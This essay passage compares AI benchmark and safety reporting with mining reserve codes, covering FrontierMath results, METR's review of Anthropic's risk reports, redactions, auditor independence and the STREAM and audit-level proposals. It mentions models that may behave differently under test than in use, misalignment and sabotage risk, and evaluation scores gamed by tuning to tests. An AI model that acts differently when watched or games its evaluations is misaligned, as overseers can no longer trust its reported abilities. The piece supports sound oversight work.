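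Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that the institute had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Besiroglu also described the 50 held-out problems as "unseen-by-OpenAI", although OpenAI was to receive the questions. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, even indirectly.

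No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. Epoch's April test didn't fully settle the matter, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems. But the released model scored 10%, so it probably hadn't memorised many answers.

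A developer that can run a private test as often as it likes can also benefit without training on it, by keeping whichever changes raise the score and so gradually fitting the model to that test. A verbal promise about training wouldn't cover this, although McAleese's denial would.

Epoch now discloses payments next to its results. It states on its methods page that xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 in 2025 and that Epoch kept full control over what it published. The company still pays the tester, as mining companies pay their consultants, but readers can find out about it.

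### A corrected test and higher scores

An unreproduced score can influence forecasts. In its assessment of a survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI gives the starting point for FrontierMath as "2.0% (24% after o3)". Epoch's own later test would have supported a starting point much lower than 24%. The forecasters' median guess for the end of the year was still close, at 40% compared with an actual best score of 40.7%.

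By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

The test has changed since o3 took it. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, because they kept reaching the limit. An audit then found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version, although their ranking was similar. Some of the rise since o3 therefore comes from a better test, and some of the answers marked wrong for o3 in 2025 may have been correct. Epoch publishes a dated log of every change, so readers can tell which scores are comparable. The log resembles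 the reconciliation that mining codes mostly leave to guidance.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the corrected test. Of the 43 problems in that tier, 41 are private, and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%, so Astra apparently missed one. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its listed score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% within hours, and to 83% by the next day. Those percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so reporting a score to one decimal place is the spurious precision that the international mining template discourages.

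### Publishing only the best drill hole

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high rank for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned the rank with an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

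*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before launching Llama 4. LMArena disputed the study's criticisms of its leaderboard. But testing 27 versions and publishing one score is somewhat like drilling 27 holes and announcing only the richest.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be, on average, about 20 points above the true rating. If the versions do differ, picking the highest-rated one is a reasonable way to develop a product, but its rating is still likely to be somewhat inflated. The company can correct for this by retesting the chosen version with fresh votes, but readers can't correct for it unless they know how many versions were tested.

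OpenAI did disclose a choice of this kind on its launch page for Astra, in a note that read "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how long the model reasons. On the same page, OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that it was looking into changing the score back, because the higher figure came from an effort level customers could not buy. On a newer ARC puzzle set, ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% in the foundation's own tests with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. Both results are independent, so test conditions need to be stated even when an outsider runs the test.

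ARC Prize set a better example when it tested the released version of o3 in 2025. On the highest setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. The foundation kept the 82% off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. If it had counted missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

### Papers that test old models

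Academic papers often make the opposite error. A study may test a cheap or outdated model, without tools or much time to reason, and then report what "AI" can't do. In *Frontier Lag* (2026, posted in May and revised in September), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this is. They searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that evaluated AI models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

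For 12,668 of these papers, they compared the strongest model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They used Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests into a single scale. In the median paper, the strongest model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which is a full version newer and belongs to a higher tier of Anthropic's range.

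Most papers don't state when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because careful authors both record dates and choose better models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. The direction of the error seems secure despite the uncertainty about its size.

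The figures on disclosure don't depend on those estimates. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text stated when the tests took place. Of those covering models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. In one hypothetical example, a study of GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search is reported in the news as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

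Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any studies on newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. A newer model might fail the same test, and they concede that a study's conclusions aren't necessarily wrong because it tested an older model.

A rule aimed only at exaggeration would miss these papers. Mining codes can lean towards caution because an investor whose mine turns out richer than estimated has little to complain about. With AI, a figure that is too low may lead a hospital to reject a useful tool or a government to overlook a dangerous ability. Stating the model version, test date and settings would help with both overstatement and understatement, and Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist that includes them.

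### The pass mark as a cut-off grade

At the Phoenix gold project, lowering the cut-off grade from 4 grams per tonne to 3 increased the indicated ounces in SRK's 2016 estimate by about a quarter, although the deposit was the same. The success rate required of the model is a similar cut-off in a capability claim.

In October 2025 the best score on a single run of FrontierMath was 29%, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. The lower figure is more useful to someone who wants to give a model a problem today, though the higher one may be a better guide to what the next models will do.

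METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes a pass mark of 50% in its main measure. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates these lengths for a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the time horizon by fitting a curve that shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer.

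Suppose a model succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. Under the S-shaped (logistic) curve that METR uses, those two points determine its success rate at every other task length.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

A company could say this model does a full day's work or that it can be trusted for three minutes. The bottom rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and a tester would need very many tasks to check them. The right pass mark also depends on the use. A programmer who can check the result in a minute may accept 50%, while someone who lets a model send payments would want much more than 99%.

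METR's measured time horizons have risen quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. Todd reports that the best 80% horizon, a stricter measure, reached three hours in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

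Anyone comparing the three-hour figure with the 12-hour or 27-hour one without noticing the pass marks would badly misjudge the trend.

### Grading a capability claim

The following three-grade scheme illustrates how a reserve-style code might classify capability claims. It is not an existing or proposed standard.

| Grade | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Reported | The developer ran the test and states the model version and settings |
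| Reproduced | Someone independent gets about the same score on the released model, with settings customers can buy |
| Confirmed | People using the model for real work get the results that the test was supposed to predict |

Four modifying factors could keep a claim in a lower category. The first is elicitation, because nobody can reproduce a score without knowing how the testers obtained it. The second is leakage, the chance that test questions or answers influenced the model's development. If the developer has had the answers, the independent tester should use problems the developer hasn't seen, or explain why leakage is unlikely to matter. The third is cost, which belongs next to the score as tonnage belongs next to ounces, since a result at $2,900 a puzzle is of little use to most customers. The fourth is reliability, meaning how often the model succeeds on one attempt and how much the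 score varies between runs.

The claims about o3 would have received these grades.

| Date | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | An unreleased o3 scores over 25% | Reported, if OpenAI had stated its settings |
| January 2025 | The same | Reported, with a warning about leakage |
| April 2025 | The released o3 scores over 25% | None, because it is a different model |
| 18 April 2025 | The released o3 scores about 10% | Reproduced |

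Even the lowest grade is generous for the December score, because "aggressive" is too vague for anyone to repeat the test. Grading the last row also takes some judgement, since OpenAI had most of the solutions, but a score that low leaves little room for memorised answers. ARC Prize's December results show why the second grade has to specify the released model. They were independent and, as far as anyone knows, correct, but they greatly overstated the performance of the model customers got in April.

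The claim about o3 fell far short of the highest grade. FrontierMath problems have a single answer that a computer can check, and solving them doesn't prove that a model is useful in research. The evidence that later models are useful is much better. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Epoch has also announced a test of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were no answers to leak.

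Grades might have discouraged people from comparing o3's "over 25%" with the 2% scored by other models, though the figure would still have made the news in 2024. Epoch had tested those other models itself, and the public could already use them. The comparison mixed a developer's best result with an outside evaluator's ordinary one, much as a mining promoter mixes inferred ounces with measured ones.

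### Whether a report can keep up

Mining companies revise their estimates of the same deposit every year or so, whereas AI developers may replace a model within three months. Canada's 45-day limit for filing a technical report would take up more than half of the time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and a report is of little use if it arrives when customers are moving to the next model.

Testing itself is fast, though. Epoch published its o3 result 119 days after OpenAI's announcement, but only two days after the model went on sale. ARC Prize published its results four days later. Epoch added GPT-6 Astra to its capability index within two weeks of launch. Most of the delay with o3 arose because OpenAI announced a score four months before it released the model. A rule could remove that delay by requiring developers either to give an independent tester early access, as OpenAI gave ARC Prize,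 or to wait until release to advertise a score.

The developer's own report needn't take long either, because the company has to know the model version, settings and number of questions to run the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, found that Astra's technical document left out the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up. Adding that number would have taken a minute. The Astra scores also changed several times in two days, which is a reason for a dated filing that records each revision. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal but that companies should report what changed.

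The objection is much stronger against the highest grade. Evidence from real work takes months to gather, and by then the developer has usually released a newer model. Most models would never get beyond the Reproduced grade, and an older model graded Confirmed might look safer to buyers than a better new one.

A record of each developer's reported and independently measured scores would stay useful longer than a grade for each model. OpenAI reported 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, and an outside evaluator measured about 10%. For o3-mini, the figures were 32% and 11%. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the test settings differed in both. With twenty such pairs, a reader could estimate on launch day how much of the company's new score an independent test would confirm.

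## METR's independent review of Anthropic's risk report

Epoch AI could check OpenAI's score for o3 because it had the test and, from April 2025, the model. Some claims are much harder to check from outside. If Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announces how much AI is speeding up the company's research, an outsider needs to read its internal records to check the claim. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, did that for eleven weeks in 2026. The opinion it published that November is probably the closest equivalent in AI to a qualified person's signed report.

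If research speeds up, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy sets what METR calls an early warning threshold for this acceleration.

### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which it kept for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the top of Anthropic's range. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing alarming details it did not have to disclose.

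Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software. It also said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The public version gave Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt expressed in a private version, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

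### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

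The scores for unreleased models were especially useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that they made it much harder to believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, as one could argue from public models alone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could date models that were never publicly released.

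METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's scores, much as the consultants at Busang relied on Bre-X's assays. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered any figures, and METR had tested some of the released models itself. But for Model 2 it had no independent check like the twin holes Freeport drilled to test Bre-X's results.

### How METR arrived at two

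METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team was not unanimous. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

The measured part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index.

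| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range below it comes largely from assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks. A capability index has no natural unit like a gram or a metre, so recent gains count for more if the hardest tasks are assumed to lie further apart in difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

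METR gave two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would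 stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but that METR's evidence may not apply to messier work.

### Why the August figure looked too low

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

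METR used Anthropic's own figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair. The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate for 1.97 but left readers with the wrong impression. Nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, and under the international mining template, Anthropic would have had to round the figure and call it approximate.

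However, METR's own estimate of two does not prove the August statement wrong. The estimate is for October, not July, and it compares the pace of improvement with an earlier period, whereas Anthropic compared research with and without AI. For example, if the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period, which would raise that number.

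In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic had also reported merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that figure in July to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed. These figures could all be roughly right, because an employee can finish the coding in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run. A reporting code would have to specify which measure companies may quote, as mining codes specify whether ounces are counted in the ground or at the plant.

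Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had.

### Anthropic's terms

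Anthropic chose METR to review its risk report. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders study the information and report their conclusions. It wanted evaluators with relevant expertise and no shares in the company.

Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, though it gave METR free use of its models. Donations fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding makes it more independent than a mining consultant, whose client pays for the work.

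Anthropic's control over what METR could publish varied between reviews, even within 2026. METR (2026) disclosed the terms for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed the terms for reviewing another part of the August report.

| Review in 2026 | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's power over the text |
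|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

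The last arrangement is the best of the three because METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Critics doubt that this amounts to independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has since published a finding unfavourable to Anthropic, which counts against the objection about social ties but doesn't address the one about revocable authority. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according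 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic could presumably ask them to leave.

Like Anthropic, a Canadian mining company can choose its own expert, but it must have one, and the expert can lose their licence. No law required Anthropic to allow METR's review, and apparently no professional body could discipline a careless AI evaluator.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

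METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the missing items hard to describe without revealing them.

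METR admitted that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its accuracy, whereas with a hidden number they mainly have to trust that METR copied it correctly.

A mining technical report, by contrast, is meant to show outsiders the data behind the expert's conclusion. When SRK cut the Phoenix estimate, it published the drill spacing, the caps on rich samples and the total it would have got with looser treatment, so another geologist could disagree with each choice. If SRK had published only the new total and a list of topics it couldn't discuss, shareholders would have learned that the estimate had collapsed but couldn't have judged whether SRK had overcorrected.

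Anthropic still has a serious reason for secrecy. A mining company owns the rights to its deposit, so a competitor who reads its drill logs can't mine it. Nobody owns a faster way of training models in quite that way, and a competitor who reads about it can try it. Publishing the details might also speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on these grounds. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

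Companies could give the same reason for redacting evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Someone besides the company and its chosen reviewer could check by reading the full version. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if there would be no report without them, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A rule could also require companies to keep the redacted evidence, as Canadian miners keep their assay certificates, and publish it after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

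Delay is also a drawback. METR published its review 113 days after the cutoff for the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, that delay was equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

### The review of the February report

METR had been more critical of an earlier report, in which Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

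METR said Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was happening.

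The May review was closer to the Canadian regulators' check of 86 technical reports than to the November assessment. METR had seen some non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic, but its main task was to check the company's reasoning. That takes much less work than spending eleven weeks inside a company, and it found a real weakness, but it could not have produced the figure of two. METR also could not make Anthropic amend the report, whereas the regulators made ten mining companies refile theirs.

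Anthropic also let METR compare drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR commented on the redaction choices. This shows that an evaluator can check whether a redaction is reasonable without revealing the redacted text.

### When a low number is the flattering one

A gold explorer gains from a high estimate, so mining codes protect investors by keeping poorly drilled rock out of the reserve. This makes the published figure smaller when the evidence is uncertain. An AI developer reporting on dangerous abilities often gains from a low estimate, because a high one may bring delays, stricter safeguards or a regulator's attention. If a code required developers to leave out any dangerous ability they had not demonstrated, they could most easily look safe by testing badly.

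A company might prefer to report a high figure for research speed in one document and a low one in another, because a doubling would please investors but raise concerns under a safety policy. A single definition would at least make the two figures comparable. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate how well their safeguards work, just as mining companies have a reason to exaggerate how many ounces they hold.

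METR thought both the February and August reports erred towards reassurance. Two reports from one company are weak evidence of bias, and honest uncertainty could have produced both errors. Still, they suggest that a reviewer should look hardest for dangers that a report leaves out.

### Grading a claim that something is absent

Mineral reporting counts undrilled rock as containing no reserve, which guards against overstatement. Reporting on dangerous AI abilities has to guard against understatement instead, so it should count an untested ability as possibly present.

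The claim "There is no gold in this hill" is also too vague to grade. Suppose a company drills vertical holes on a square grid, looking for a round ore body 50 metres across that could lie anywhere. With holes 100 metres apart, it has about a 20% chance of hitting the body. At 50 metres the chance is 79%, and at 35 metres a hit is certain, though that grid would still miss a body 10 metres across 94% of the time. If the 35-metre grid finds nothing, the company can claim with confidence that the hill contains no body of 50 metres or more, but not that it contains no gold. A safety claim should likewise state a size, such as the hardest dangerous task that the tests would have revealed.

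The number of attempts matters as much. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3%, 100 straight failures would happen slightly less than one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard the test only just rules out that rate. It can't rule out 2%, a rate at which someone else who tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out 0.3%, the testers would need about 1,000 failures, and they would also have to be as skilled as the people they were worried about.

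Anthropic's August report already uses words to grade its confidence that a risk is absent. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" and supports this with four arguments that each justify only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In a mining code the weaker confidence sets the category, so four moderate arguments could not produce a strong label, but here they might. Suppose that, from even odds, each "unlikely" argument alone would reduce the chance to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If all four are independent, together they reduce it to about 2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the chance stays near 20%. One weakness they share is that a model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use. Anyone applying a similar code to AI would have to judge how much the arguments overlap, which is harder than finding the weakest one.

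The following grades show how a code might handle such claims. They are an illustration, not an existing or proposed standard.

| Grade | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Presumed present | Nothing; this applies until someone runs adequate tests |
| Not found | Testers state how hard they looked and report no success |
| Bounded | The model, with the best available tools and many attempts, fails at easier tasks that the dangerous one would require |

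METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how hard the last grade is to reach. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not set a limit. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That claim states the scale of work it covers, as it should, but it rested partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, so it would be graded "Not found".

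Any such grade should also expire. Unlike a gold deposit, a model can gain something after it is assessed: better tools can give it a new ability, and its successor may have that ability without them. If testers judge that a model is a year short of a dangerous ability and the pace of progress then doubles, the ability is only six months away. METR published its results for Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after those for Mythos 5.

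## Proposals for evidence tiers and independent auditors in AI

METR and Anthropic agreed on different terms for each of their 2026 reviews, and each developer chooses what to put in its *system card*, the report it issues with a model. Researchers have proposed more uniform rules for how a developer describes a test, how deeply an outsider examines the company, and how much an author may conclude from evidence that few people can see.

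### Twenty-eight questions about a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its 28 criteria, in six groups, apply to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report should state |
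|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of attacker and which ability the test concerns |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and who or what marked them |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version and which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no comparison |
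| Interpretation | 5 | What result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong |

Some criteria are alternatives. A developer that used only automated marking, for instance, can skip the three criteria about human graders.

Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and meeting the full criterion earns one. For the number of questions, the minimum is to report how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires reporting the original test's length and explaining how the developer chose that part. Otherwise the developer could keep the hardest questions and make the model look safer than it is.

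Everything must appear in the one report, even details already public elsewhere. A developer loses no credit for leaving out information that would help an attacker, provided it shows that information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes the body's statement about it in the report.

The document that OpenAI issued with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 includes a hallucination test result that illustrates STREAM's scoring, although STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that OpenAI left out the number of questions. Stating that number is the minimum requirement for the relevant STREAM criterion, so the result would score zero on it. The omission matters because a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on 50 questions and less than 1 point on 5,000.

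OpenAI gave more detail on one biology test in its report on o3, explaining that it had turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. Human scores on the original test are no longer a fair baseline, because people can guess at multiple-choice questions. STREAM requires developers who use human scores to describe any such difference between the test people took and the one the model took.

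### Ruling an ability out

STREAM's most useful criterion for safety claims covers what a test score would show about a dangerous ability. A "rule out" threshold is a score low enough to give high confidence that the model lacks the ability, and a "rule in" threshold is one high enough to show that the model has it. For half credit, the developer must state whether the test could provide strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must give the score ranges, justify them and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test. If the test matters little to the safety assessment, the developer can get full credit by saying so.

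McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a model answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Science undergraduates, who serve as the novices, score 60%. Answering the questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it has the ability, and would call for further tests. With this kind of reasoning, a claim that a model lacks some ability could reach the "Bounded" grade suggested in the previous section.

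The example doesn't account for chance. Suppose the test has 48 questions, each marked right or wrong, and the model gets 24 right. Its score is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%, so its true success rate could still be above the novices' 60%. For the whole interval to fall below 60%, the model would have to get no more than 22 right. Under the example's wording, though, a score of 28 right would be enough to rule the ability out. STREAM requires developers to report the uncertainty, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

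McCaslin and colleagues say they are grading the reporting, not the test. A report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. Canadian regulators similarly scored 86 technical reports on 33 points without doing any drilling themselves.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors go inside AI companies to examine evidence that will never be in a public report, then tell the public how far to rely on their conclusions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

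| Level | Time and access | What a reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
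| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, constant monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but would probably miss fraud. At Busang, an AAL-1 auditor might have read the assay certificates and interviewed the geologists. An AAL-2 auditor would also have repeated some of the assays, but would have assumed that nobody was salting the samples.

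AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they examined is the one customers get. That would have mattered for o3, because the version ARC Prize tested in December 2024 was not the one OpenAI released.

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a finding that is correct about one model but misleads readers about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly approve a public product while staff use a riskier model internally, or the developer might loosen a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, and they want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

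Brundage and colleagues judge that the best audits at the end of 2025 reached AAL-1, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first at that level. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They think AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. By these definitions, METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's research speed seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because METR saw internal data but could not test the unreleased models.

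Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and so have an interest in the idea. But the group openly describes what the lower levels would miss.

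### Who may see the evidence

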